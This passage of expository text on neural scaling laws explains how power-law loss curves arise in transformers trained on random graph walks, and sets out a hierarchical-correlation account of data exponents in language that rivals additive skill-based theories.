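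Loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. The loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. All-or-nothing learning of links would have made it fall exponentially, because no link is much more common than another. The best exponential curve for data had 24 times the squared error of the power law.

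This experiment shows that uneven frequencies are not the only source of power laws, but the total loss could still be a sum of losses over many small skills. A program that counts how often each step occurs improves its estimates gradually, and its excess loss falls as 1/D. The sum of losses over links learned this way is a power law even if all links are equally common. The assumption that learning is all-or-nothing fails here.

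The most specific rival comes from research on the layered structure of language. Cagnetta and colleagues start from two measurements. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a limit as n^−γ when a reader can see n earlier tokens, and the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. With D tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^−1/2, so a model can only detect correlations up to the distance n at which n^−β equals D^−1/2. That distance grows as D^(1/(2β)), and the reducible loss falls as

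D^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if γ were 0.3 and β were 0.75, a hundred times as much text would make the usable context about 22 times longer and reduce the loss by 60 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.2.

The formula has no adjustable numbers, and its predictions closely matched the learning curves of transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Unlike the additive model, it also predicts that the separate loss curves for predictions with 10, 50 or 100 tokens of context will merge into one after rescaling the loss by n^−γ and the amount of text by n^(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues observed this.

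Their test depends partly on the models, because they could not count all long contexts in the text and had to estimate γ from the losses of trained transformers. Still, they predicted the exponent from properties of the text, and nobody has predicted it from skill frequencies. Separate skills could underlie the same curves if rarer skills tended to need longer contexts, but an additive theory would then have to explain why the skills' frequencies follow γ and β.
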